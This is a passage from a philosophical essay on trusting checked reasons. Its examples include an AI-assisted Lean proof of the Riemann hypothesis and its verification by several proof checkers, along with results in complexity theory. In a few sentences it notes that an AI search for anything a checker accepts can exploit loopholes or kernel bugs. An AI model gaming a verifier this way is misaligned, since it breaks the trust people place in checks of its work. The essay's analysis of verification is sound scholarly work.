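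These cases make the claim of transparency harder to defend. People understood the procedure that the kernel was supposed to follow, and its code was public, but in one rare case the code did not follow the procedure, and for some time nobody noticed. Burge's entitlement also lasts only while a person has no grounds for doubt, and since July 2026 anyone who follows Lean has had such grounds. They now need empirical evidence that the current version is better, such as the fix, the tests and the verdicts of other checkers. Tymoczko seems closer to the truth about actual software. A defender of Burge could answer that this evidence only removes the doubt, after which the old entitlement returns. Even so, a recipient who has looked at the evidence is not trusting the checker blindly.

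### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood family, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof in a four-page note. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes the note, in which he wrote that he believed he had discovered the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's model, and that the method also settles a generalised version of the hypothesis.

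According to the note described in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), serious work began on 6 October, the breakthrough came on 15 November and the generalised result followed the next day. Alpöge steered the research but acknowledged that Claude was far ahead of him by the end and that he had not mastered all the mathematics.

Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at ten seconds a line for eight hours a day would take more than sixteen years, and a reader who misjudged one line in 1,000 would make about 17,000 mistakes.

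People had little reason to take Alpöge's announcement of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on trust. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that nearly all of them are wrong. Alpöge's employer was also about to list on the stock market, and *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) reports that he had asked its chief executive whether he could announce the result.

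The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, which the non-profit that develops Lean endorsed. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics and the only thing Alpöge's code directly depends on.) IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces the full statement, in which the communities declare "full confidence" that the proof is correct. They go through four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posed on his blog on 12 November for any proof that someone says Lean has verified. Buzzard published the questions eight days before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have chosen them to suit this proof.

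| Buzzard's question | What the verifiers did | What a recipient still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | Took the statement from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed it | The experts' reading of the definition |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file of raw proof steps | That they did so and reported it honestly |
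| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and compared it with Alpöge's theorem using two independent tools | The two comparison tools |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Ran the raw file through several checkers, including Lean's own kernel | That no flaw, or set of flaws, gets past them all |

Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis was older than the proof, since *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described it. Whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend by it is a separate problem. The raw file contains only proof steps and no programs, so a malicious program of the kind Hulin's bug required would have had no chance to interfere with the checkers.

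Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a detailed public log of his checks. All 175,187 files compiled without an error. HeadTopics reports that nanoda accepted the proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds, and that a newer checker called con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds. Lean4lean also passed every file, though five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. That is a small example of incompleteness, since the checker had at first failed to accept a correct proof. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it has no hidden assumption like the one in Trail of Bits' version of Fermat.

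*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November Sutherland was still waiting for the official kernel to replay the complete raw file, although the joint statement had already listed the official kernel among the checkers that accepted it. According to Techno-Science (2026), Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo replicated the checks and found no errors.

Understanding AI wrote that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. After Collatz, this is less reassuring than it would have been in June. Claude had to produce code that Lean would accept, and a search for anything that passes can find a loophole, as AlphaEvolve's sometimes did. The danger would be greatest if different checkers had related bugs.

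Suppose 1% of proofs like this are genuine, and each of three checkers passes one false proof in 100, independently of the others. Then one false proof in a million gets past all three, and a proof that passes has a 99.99% chance of being genuine. If the checkers also share a fault, such as code that one programmer copied from another, and it lets one false proof in 1,000 past all of them, that chance drops to 91%. Adding more checkers with the same fault will hardly raise it.

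The November checks were stronger on this point than those of July. The programmers of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, supplied formal proofs that these two programs cannot accept a false proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory. Such a proof addresses the sort of mistake that let the Collatz disproof through, where the code failed to follow the rules. It does not cover a faulty chip, and some other checker has to confirm it. The length of Alpöge's proof is also weak evidence that it did not exploit a bug. Once a checker accepts a contradiction, proving anything else takes only a few more lines, so someone exploiting a bug would have little reason to write 17 million. A search could still have used a bug to get past a single hard step in an otherwise valid proof.

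Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of a problem was "approximately zero", according to Xataka. That looks reasonable, but it is a judgement about particular programs and the people who tested them, and nobody could have reached it by logic alone.

### Running the check and hearing about it

Dozens of people compiled the proof, but millions only read that it had passed. Those readers are relying on testimony, and they seem to face the same dilemma again with a different source, because a newspaper reader can't assess the joint statement any more than they could have assessed Alpöge's note.

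Burge also has a response to this. He argued in 1993 that people are entitled to accept what others tell them if they can understand it, unless they have stronger reasons not to. But readers had such a reason here, since nearly all announcements of this kind turn out to be wrong. Alpöge's word was therefore not enough on 20 November, when IBTimes UK reported that nobody had independently verified the proof. Whether the reports of 21 November were enough depends on how much they added to Alpöge's word.

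Agreement among many people adds little if they are all repeating one person. Goldman's 2001 example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds nothing to his own opinion. Alpöge's dozens of verifiers, by contrast, each compiled the code on their own machines and got the same file, which makes it very unlikely that someone lied, had a corrupted copy or used a broken computer. But they all ran Lean, so their agreement doesn't protect against a bug in Lean. For that, readers depend on the smaller group who ran the other checkers.

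The joint statement also came from an interested party. The people who build Lean and Mathlib were vouching for a proof based on their own software, the day after its most famous success. Readers have some protection because anyone could have contradicted the statement. The files were public, and nanoda's 28-minute check ran on 80 processor threads, which a person can rent by the hour. A false report of a pass would have gone unexposed only if everyone who tried the check stayed silent. Few readers will ever try it, and those who could but don't are still relying on others to have done so. But the claim they rely on would be easy to expose if it were false, unlike the referees' 99% certainty about Hales's proof.

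So the six steps for the escape hold for Sutherland, but only indirectly for someone who read about him. That reader's ground for belief is the ordinary kind that philosophers of testimony have always discussed, and it depends on other people's honesty and competence. Defenders should concede this, since it would be strange to say that a newspaper reader has verified the Riemann hypothesis.

### Whether the regress is vicious

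A regress of reasons is vicious if it leaves every belief in it without support. The critics' full demand is that recipients check everything they rely on, including their own memory, which nobody has ever done. Someone who finds a factor or a proof unaided relies on memory and eyesight just as much as someone who checks one, and usually for longer. If relying on unchecked faculties leaves the checker's belief without support, the same is true of the finder's.

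The critic can then no longer use the other half of the dilemma, which held that deference is pointless for people who could establish the claim for themselves. By this standard, there are no such people. An argument that rules out all knowledge cannot also show that deferring is worse than working alone. Hume saw that his own argument led to this general scepticism, and remarked that nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe.

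The critics have a better argument if they drop the demand for total checking and ask only whether the new object of trust is better than the old one. With Alpöge's proof, trust moves from a language model whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and whose success on one theorem is limited evidence about the next, to a handful of small public programs that treat every proof the same way. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site from Lean, runs competing checkers on valid proofs they should accept and invalid ones they should reject. It ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, then by speed. Nobody could test a language model's mathematical judgement so directly, because the model has no fixed rules from which a tester could recognise a wrong verdict.

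A clean record under testing is weaker evidence that a checker is sound if the people trying to break it have become much more capable. Until recently, nearly everything that Lean's kernel examined came from people who wanted to prove theorems and were not looking for bugs in it. In the developers' account of the Collatz bug, Joachim Breitner suggests that the two bugs came to light so close together because strong AI models can now find them. If so, the kernel's years of reliability with human proofs are weak evidence of how it would fare against a model searching for anything it will accept. Defenders can use the same models, as Hulin showed in July and Trail of Bits in September, and each bug they find and report is one fewer for a false proof to use. It is hard to say which side gains more. For now it seems wise to be more cautious about a proof that has passed one checker than about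 one that has passed several, and more cautious still if the source had reason to cheat.

Moving trust to a few checkers also concentrates the risk. A referee's mistake usually affects one paper, but an undiscovered bug in a kernel could affect every result that depends on it, and mathematicians are now putting a great many AI proofs through the same kernel. The damage would probably be limited, because once the bug is fixed, anyone can run a stored proof through the corrected checker to find out whether it relied on the bug.

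## The case that a checked source no longer matters

Some critics accept that a recipient can have good grounds for trusting a check, run it, and find that the claim passes. They think this success counts against the escape. Someone who has divided RSA-260 by Lu's number would be just as sure that the number is a factor if it had come on an unsigned postcard. The critics conclude that the charge of idleness still applies, since a recipient who has checked the reason has no further use for the source's word.

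### How a passed check screens off the source

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term "screening off" in 1956. A falling barometer makes a storm more likely for someone who knows nothing else about the weather. But someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer, so the pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. In symbols, with C for a claim, E for a passed check and S for the source's word, E screens off S from C when

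P(C | E and S) = P(C | E)

Whether passing a check makes the source irrelevant depends on how often false claims pass. Suppose two sources each make 1,000 claims and offer support for all of them. The careful source is right 900 times and the careless one 100 times. Suppose also that every true claim passes the check.

| False-pass rate | Chance that a passed claim is true, careful source | Chance that a passed claim is true, careless source |
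|---|---|---|
| No check at all | 90% | 10% |
| 1 in 5 | 97.8% | 35.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 91.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.99% | 99.1% |
| Zero | 100% | 100% |

Passing the check multiplies the odds that a claim is true by c/f, where c is the rate at which true claims pass and f is the rate at which false ones do. The source's record affects only the starting odds, which are 9 to 1 for the careful source and 1 to 9 for the careless one. If false claims never pass, the check screens off the source completely, and the starting odds no longer matter. If one in five false claims passes, as with the car that starts anyway, the recipient should still care a great deal about who made the claim.

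Alpöge's announcement of 20 November illustrates the difference. Besides the proof, he mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could check the page count, but newspapers repeated it on his word. Three days later he said that he had been joking, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* (2026) reported, and there was no longer any reason to believe the figure. His admission gave nobody a reason to doubt the theorem, because other people had already run the Lean files.

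When a claim fails a check, its source still affects how likely it is to be true. If the check rejects every false claim but also 5% of true ones, a failed claim has a 31% chance of being true if it came from the careful source, and about a 0.6% chance if it came from the careless one. It therefore makes sense to ask the careful source for a corrected version and to ignore the careless one.

Screening also fails if the check works less well on some sources than on others. Tanswell and Berg argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that a language model's proofs cannot give properly mathematical justification, and that neither human checking nor computer verification can make up for this. Part of their case is that people find a language model's proof harder to check than a human one. Suppose that half of the proofs from each kind of author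 are valid, and that a referee passes all the valid ones. If the referee also passes one in 50 of the flawed human proofs and one in five of the flawed but fluent machine ones, a human proof that passes is 98% likely to be valid, and a machine proof only 83%. The referee then has a good reason to ask who wrote the proof. This objection seems serious for proofs that people read, but it doesn't apply to checking a factorization by multiplying the two factors, which gives the same answer whoever chose them.

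### A slave boy and a schoolroom

Plato's *Meno* contains an early example of someone confirming an answer he could not have found himself. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and an area of four square feet. He asks one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry, for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy tries four feet, which gives an area of 16 square feet, then three, which gives nine, and then admits that he does not know.

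Socrates adds three more squares to make a large one of four feet by four. He draws a diagonal across each small square, and the four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. The boy agrees that each diagonal cuts a small square in half. He counts four halves inside the tilted square and two in the original, and says that four is double two. The side he wanted is therefore the diagonal of the original square. Its length is the square root of eight, about 2.83 feet, which no fraction expresses exactly, so the boy could have kept trying measurements forever without finding it.

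Socrates insists that he has only asked questions and that the answers are the boy's own. He explains this by saying that the soul remembers what it learned before birth. A reader can reject that theory and still agree that the boy bases his answer on the figure rather than on Socrates's authority. It is less clear how carefully the boy checks. Socrates never shows him a false diagram, and a boy who agreed with everything would have answered many of the questions correctly. The best evidence that he is checking is that he supplies the numbers himself and gives up his first two answers when they produce the wrong area.

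Augustine draws a more general conclusion in *De Magistro* ("On the Teacher"), a dialogue with his son Adeodatus from about 389. He argues that words are signs and can only prompt a listener to look. When a pupil hears something that the mind can see for itself, the pupil judges it by consulting the truth within, which Augustine identifies with Christ. He remarks that nobody sends a child to school to find out what the teacher thinks. In his view, pupils credit the teacher only because so little time passes between hearing the words and seeing that they are true.

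In one of Augustine's examples, an Epicurean who thinks that the soul dies with the body recites the arguments for its immortality, and a listener who can judge such arguments sees that they are right. The listener cannot be accepting the conclusion on the speaker's authority, because the speaker does not believe it. Augustine allows that believing other people is often useful, but he does not count it as knowledge.

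### Transferable proofs

Easwaran (2009) says in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* that mathematical journals have a similar standard. He calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert would become convinced of its conclusion just by considering each step. In such a proof, he writes, "nothing about the method by which the propositions were generated is essential," so the reader does not have to take anything on the author's word.

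He admits that nobody could live like this outside mathematics, because people have to believe road signs and friends who say they will come to dinner. Mathematicians have a particular reason to do it, since being good at one part of the subject doesn't guarantee being good at another. A friend of Easwaran's described the model theorist Boris Zilber as "everywhere locally wrong but globally right," because his conjectures kept turning out false but led people to prove interesting related results. A specialist who admired such a person's work still would not want to copy their degree of confidence in a theorem.

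Easwaran contrasts transferable proofs with ones that rely on chance. One of these uses DNA to test whether a network of one-way streets has a route that visits every junction exactly once. A researcher makes strands of DNA that stand for the junctions and streets and that join up only where a street leads from one junction to the next. The researcher mixes many copies in a test tube and filters out every strand that does not visit each junction exactly once. If a strand is left, its sequence gives a route, which any reader can trace on the map. If none is left, there is almost certainly no such route, and the researcher can make the remaining doubt as small as they like by using more copies. But a reader of the published paper has only the author's word that the experiment took place and that the tube was empty. So the procedure's proof is transferable only if it finds a route. Easwaran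 says much the same about primality tests that use random numbers, because a reader cannot tell whether the author chose the numbers at random.

Transferability benefits the community, since the researcher with the empty test tube may already be fully confident. Members of the community need not grant anyone special authority, and later readers with stricter standards can go back and find mistakes. Easwaran is describing what mathematicians accept, and leaves open whether they are right to insist on transferability. If the description is accurate, mathematicians go to some trouble to make the author's word unnecessary, which would be odd if that made the author useless.

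Easwaran treats computer proofs as a borderline case, since a reader can verify any stretch of the reasoning but has to rely on a machine for the whole. Tanswell and Berg doubt that the proof of the four-colour theorem is transferable, because the computer did the steps that are too numerous for a person to consider. In a footnote, they say they are not entirely convinced that the cases are beyond human patience, since the mobile game *Candy Crush Saga* has 17,495 levels.

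Many accepted proofs fall short of transferability simply because they contain mistakes. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure, runs to around 10,000 pages. Tanswell and Berg report that even the mathematicians who worked on it believe it contains many errors. Those mathematicians accept it because they think it is fixable, meaning that experts could easily correct the errors without substantial new mathematics. Grigori Perelman's 2002 and 2003 papers on the Poincaré conjecture also had gaps and some incorrect statements, which other mathematicians repaired over the following years.

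The steps of such a proof cannot convince a careful reader by themselves, because some of them are wrong. The reader's confidence depends partly on believing that somebody can fix them, and the author's identity is evidence about that. A gap in a paper by Perelman is more likely to be fixable than the same gap in a paper by a stranger. So in much of ordinary mathematics, who wrote a proof still matters somewhat after a reader has checked it. Formal proofs do not allow for fixable errors in this way, because Lean's kernel rejects a file with even one wrong step, however easy the repair would be.

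### Three meanings of "idle"

Where the screening is complete, what follows depends on what the critics mean by calling the source idle. They could mean any of these:

- The source made no difference to what the recipient believes.
- The source makes no difference to what justifies the belief.
- The source made no difference to which well-grounded beliefs were within the recipient's reach.

Screening off is a relation between pieces of evidence and a claim, so it bears directly only on justification. The critics are right about justification, because once someone has done the division, Lu's word gives them no further reason to believe the claim.

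Lu still changed what people believe. Before 3 September, nobody outside Cognition believed that any particular 130-digit number divided RSA-260. Afterwards many people did, because Lu had posted one. They would now keep that belief even if he retracted his claim, but he is the cause of it.

It also doesn't follow that they could already have reached the belief on their own. They could have done a division on any day of the previous 35 years, but they had no way to pick the right prime to divide by. The slave boy is in much the same position, because Socrates drew the diagonals for him, even though Socrates's authority gives him no ground for the answer.

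Thomas Aquinas answered Augustine along these lines in the 1250s. He compared a teacher to a doctor, who helps cause a patient's recovery even though the body heals by its own powers. Modern terms for this distinction come from Reichenbach, who in 1938 separated the context of discovery (how someone comes upon an idea) from the context of justification (how one defends it). After a sound check, Lu is still part of the context of discovery but no longer part of the context of justification.

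The critics have shown only that Lu is not part of the grounds for accepting his factor once it has been checked. The dilemma needs more than that, because premise 3 concerns what a recipient gains by relying on the source. The people who checked Lu's factor gained a well-grounded truth that they would otherwise have lacked.

### Whether this is still deference

A critic may reply that the recipient gained something, but not by deferring. Whether this is right depends partly on what "deferring" means. Philosophers disagree about that, and their disagreement helps to settle the question.

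Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority, such as an arbitrator, gives people a reason for action that replaces their own reasons on the matter, whereas ordinary advice only adds to them. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea, called preemption, to belief. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025), which applies the debate to AI systems, sets out the track-record argument for preemption. If a source is reliably better than you, mixing in your own judgement is likely to make you less accurate.

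Suppose a source answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a recipient answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 23% of the questions, with the source right on 19% of all questions and the recipient right on the other 4%. A recipient who always sides with the source is right 95% of the time. One who keeps their own view in half of the disagreements, picked at random, is right only 87.5% of the time.

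Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which the recipient weighs the source's answer together with their own reasons. In this example, someone who weighs everything correctly gives the same answers as the preemptionist, because the source is more likely to be right whenever it disagrees with the recipient. But the preemptionist is 95% sure of every answer, while the person who weighs everything is about 99% sure when their own judgment agrees with the source's and 83% sure when it doesn't, which matches how often the answers are right in each case.

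Lange's own version tells users to defer to a proven AI system by default but to hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- The system shows bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange worries that AI systems do not show signs of failure such as hesitation, and that a doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has nothing to replace it with. A certificate helps with both problems, since a failed check signals that something is wrong and a passed one gives the recipient their own ground for accepting the answer.

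Neither the preemption view nor the total-evidence view counts a fully checked belief as deference. For a preemptionist, deferring means setting one's own reasons aside, and someone who checks an answer by doing the division is using their own reasons. On the total-evidence view, the source's word is still evidence, but it adds no support after a sound check. If a rough check lets through one false claim in five, however, the recipient should combine its result with the source's track record, and the belief is partly deferential. The total-evidence view handles these mixed cases naturally, while preemption seems to require the recipient to ignore either the check or the source.

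So the critics are right about the word "deference". But the dilemma concluded that *relying* on a source is always idle or groundless. People relied on Lu when they took his number to be worth testing. They needed very little ground for this, since the test took one division, and relying on him led them to a truth they had no other way of getting. If the test had taken a month of computing, they would have needed a better reason to run it, and the obvious place to look would have been Lu's record.

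### Having a reason and knowing that there is one

The critics say that once the recipient has checked a reason, the belief rests on that reason. This is true of the factors of 8,051. The number is composite because 83 × 97 = 8,051, and anyone who has done the multiplication knows that fact. But a person can also have evidence that a reason exists without having the reason. For example, quick tests show that RSA-260 is composite without finding a factor.

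Alpöge's 17 million lines belong with the quick tests. When Andrew Sutherland's machine accepted them, he gained excellent evidence that a valid chain of reasoning leads from the axioms to the Riemann hypothesis, but the check did not enable him to think it through. He no longer needed to rely on Alpöge's word, just as if he had followed the reasoning himself. But Augustine's argument no longer applies, because it depends on the pupil seeing the truth for himself, and nobody had yet seen the truth of the Riemann hypothesis in that way.

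Sutherland lacked understanding, and Alison Hills gave a useful account of it in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She argues that people can know that something is true, and even know why, without understanding why. Suppose that p is true because of q. Someone who understands this can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can work out p from q, offer q when asked to explain p, and do the same in similar cases that nobody has explained to them. Hills's example is Eleanor, who learns from a reliable friend that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor may know it, but she could not work out from her friend's word alone whether wearing leather is also wrong.

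The slave boy passes some of these tests and would probably fail others, such as being asked to triple the square. Socrates makes a similar point when he tells Meno that the boy's new opinions are like a dream, and will become knowledge only if someone asks the boy the same questions many times and in different ways.

Alpöge was also in an in-between position. His proof builds on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which settled a simpler analogue of the hypothesis with a tool that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his description of the substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude proposed that for a sum of length X the chain should have √X links. Alpöge could describe this step and roughly explain its purpose. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved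 Riemann Hypothesis* describes a footnote about the parts Claude had worked out. Alpöge had drawn his account of them from a machine-written summary, and he warned that it "might make zero sense." McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Many mathematicians think this lack matters more. On 11 September, ten weeks before Alpöge's announcement, Tao published a declaration that he and 24 other Fields medalists had signed (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). The signatories accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They say a famous solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until a student could learn them from a textbook. Mass-producing verdicts of true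 or false breaks that link between solutions and new ideas, and the signatories fear that it could "destroy fertile ground." Tao said of the Riemann proof, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" (*An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, The New Indian Express).

After a proof has been checked, its source can still help people understand it. An explanation is not evidence for the theorem, so the passed check does not make it redundant. In the days after the announcement, mathematicians went back to the same AI systems for this help. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions of the proof, one of about 300,000 lines for readability and one of about 76,000 for compactness. Michael Rubinstein wrote a 265-page account of the ideas with help from Claude and two other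 systems, though several steps still lacked proofs that people could follow. On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley drew on all this work for a six-page note for human readers, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

Augustine would still have a point here. A source can lay out an explanation, but readers have to follow it themselves, however much they trust the author.

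### When knowing that it is true is enough

Defenders of the escape can reply that recipients often need only the truth. Socrates himself says later in the *Meno* that a man who has a correct opinion about the road to Larissa, but has never travelled it, will guide people there as well as a man who knows the way.

Number theory has many travellers of this kind, because mathematicians have proved many results that assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Some programs that work with a prime p need a number that no square leaves as a remainder when divided by p. Eric Bach proved in 1990 that, if the hypothesis holds, there is always one smaller than twice the square of the natural logarithm of p, so for a prime as long as Lu's factor, a program trying 2, 3, 4 and so on will succeed before it reaches 180,000. The programmer needs the hypothesis to be true but has no use for theta lifts.

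Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, takes the reply further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. That observation is accurate, and Easwaran makes it too, though Nguyen's employer sells AI. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, accepts the distinction between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why. He objects that universities and journals have rewarded the output of papers for decades, so mathematicians are in a poor position to blame machines for producing so much.

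How far the reply succeeds depends on what the recipient already believed. FunSearch settled whether a cap set of size 512 existed, which nobody had known. By contrast, mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes, and prized the problem largely because they expected a proof to require new mathematics. For them, the check mostly confirmed what they already thought. Hindustan Times quoted James Maynard of Oxford as saying, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who defended Alpöge's decision to release the proof, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things."

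Plato expected a stable opinion to come with an understanding of why it is true. Socrates says that correct opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, which run away unless someone ties them down, and that working out why an opinion is true ties it down. A passed check can also secure an opinion against a rival's doubts or the source's own change of mind, even when the recipient has no idea why the opinion is true.

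## How much can be checked that could not be found

The escape works only for reasons that a recipient can check but could not have found. If these came only from factoring and a handful of puzzles, the dilemma would still apply to most deference, even if the escape works for Eric Lu's 130 digits. Computer scientists have studied the gap between finding and checking since the early 1970s. They have not proved that the gap is as large as it appears, but they have shown that a recipient who can question the source can check far more than one who only receives an answer.

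### Certificates for "yes" and for "no"

Port's *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi* explains the standard example as a party-planning problem. A host wants a guest list that satisfies every rule about who will come with whom. In the version called 3-SAT, each rule offers three options, such as "invite Anna, or invite Boris, or leave out Clara", and the list must satisfy at least one of them. Ten possible guests give 1,024 lists, and 266 give more lists than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yet anyone who receives a list can check it against the rules one at a time. At ten seconds a rule, checking 1,000 rules takes less than three hours.

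The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a certificate whose length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer within such a limit without a certificate.

In a simple formal language, a million-line proof of a statement is also a certificate that the statement has a proof of at most a million lines. In 1956, Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann asking how quickly a machine could find proofs of a given length. He thought that if the time grew only a little faster than the length, machines could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions.

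A "no" is harder to support than a "yes". To show that no guest list works, a source must rule out every possible list, and giving one that fails barely helps.

Some "no" answers do have certificates. Suppose the question is whether 83 has any factors besides 1 and itself. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime number has a short certificate. The one for 83 consists of the number 2 and the prime factors of 82, which are 2 and 41. Dividing 2^82 by 83 leaves a remainder of 1, while dividing 2^41 or 2^2 by 83 does not, and only a prime can pass all three tests. Nobody knows whether every "no" to an NP question has a short certificate. Most complexity theorists expect that the "no" answers to 3-SAT do not, but proving this would also prove that P and NP are different, which is still an open problem.

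*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, distinguishes the problem as a precise mathematical conjecture with a million-dollar prize from the broader question of whether people can efficiently compute everything they can efficiently verify. If P equals NP, there is a method that finds certificates for every NP question in a time that grows like a fixed power of the question's length, and in that sense the gap between finding and checking is never very large.

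The escape depends on this less than it might seem to. P and NP describe how the work grows for the hardest questions as they get longer, not how hard a particular question is for a particular person. A method whose time grew like the hundredth power of the length would put 3-SAT in P but would be too slow to help anyone plan a party. A very wide gap between finding and checking is not enough by itself either, because no source can offer a working guest list that nobody can find. The escape needs certificates that the source can produce and the recipient cannot. The source may have more computers, a better idea, better luck, or inside knowledge. For example, the people who made RSA-260 knew its factors because they had multiplied them together.

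### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026 many researchers relied on an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It holds that for some number b greater than 1, perhaps only 1.0001, any method for 3-SAT needs at least about b^n steps on the hardest cases with n guests. A stronger form holds that as the rules get longer, no method does substantially better than trying every list.

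Mathematicians have found methods faster than exhaustive search for 3-SAT, but these only lower b, the base of the exponential. Kovacs-Deak (2021), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, lists one that takes about 1.308^n steps. For 300 guests, that is about 10^35 steps, compared with 2 × 10^90 for trying every guest list.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, and Anthropic published its own refutation a few hours later. According to Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, the two companies' models reached the result independently. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* says OpenAI's method counts all the working lists exactly, without using chance. Its running time grows more slowly than b^n for every b above 1. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz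 vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the version checked in Lean has a slightly weaker time limit than the paper's, but one that still refutes the hypothesis.

People could check the refutation before they could follow it. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that OpenAI's model found it on 16 October and that the company had checked it in Lean by the next day. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reported that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable. He told AFP, in an interview that appears in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that the same researchers used to do both the solving and the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining. He now expects AI to do much or most of the solving and leave the rest of the work to people, at least until next year.

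In practice, the gap for 3-SAT has hardly changed. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives the new running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). If we take that formula and 1.308^n at face value, ignoring constant factors, the new method becomes faster only at around a million guests. At that size, either method would need a number of steps more than 120,000 digits long, while a laptop could check a proposed guest list against four million rules in about a second. The number field sieve, which Lu used, could already factor numbers in less than exponential time, but RSA-260 was still out of nearly everyone's reach.

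A long record of failure is now weaker evidence that a better method does not exist. *An Invitation to “Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems”* (2026), a survey from January, called the stronger hypothesis "well-accepted". It also noted that researchers had wrongly believed exhaustive search unbeatable for several other classic problems. Both hypotheses were refuted nine months later, because the stronger one implies the weaker. Ryan Williams of MIT had already written in the slides for a talk, *On the Strong Exponential*, that he believed the stronger hypothesis was false, and that this was a minority opinion. On 25 October, the day before OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) published a post in *Computational Complexity* headed "When is it plausible that a result is optimal?"

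The escape does not require the gap between what a recipient can check and what they can find to be permanent. But a recipient who cannot find a reason this year may be able to find it next year, especially if they can rent the same AI system as the source. The source's help would then only save them time and money.

Some of these gaps have been proved. In November an Anthropic model proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that the conjecture concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table it is a sum of more than six billion products. The proof shows that no procedure using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows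 like a fixed power of the table's size. It does not settle P versus NP. Neither does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because the new method for 3-SAT is still far too slow to put the problem in P.

### When an answer is no easier to check than to find

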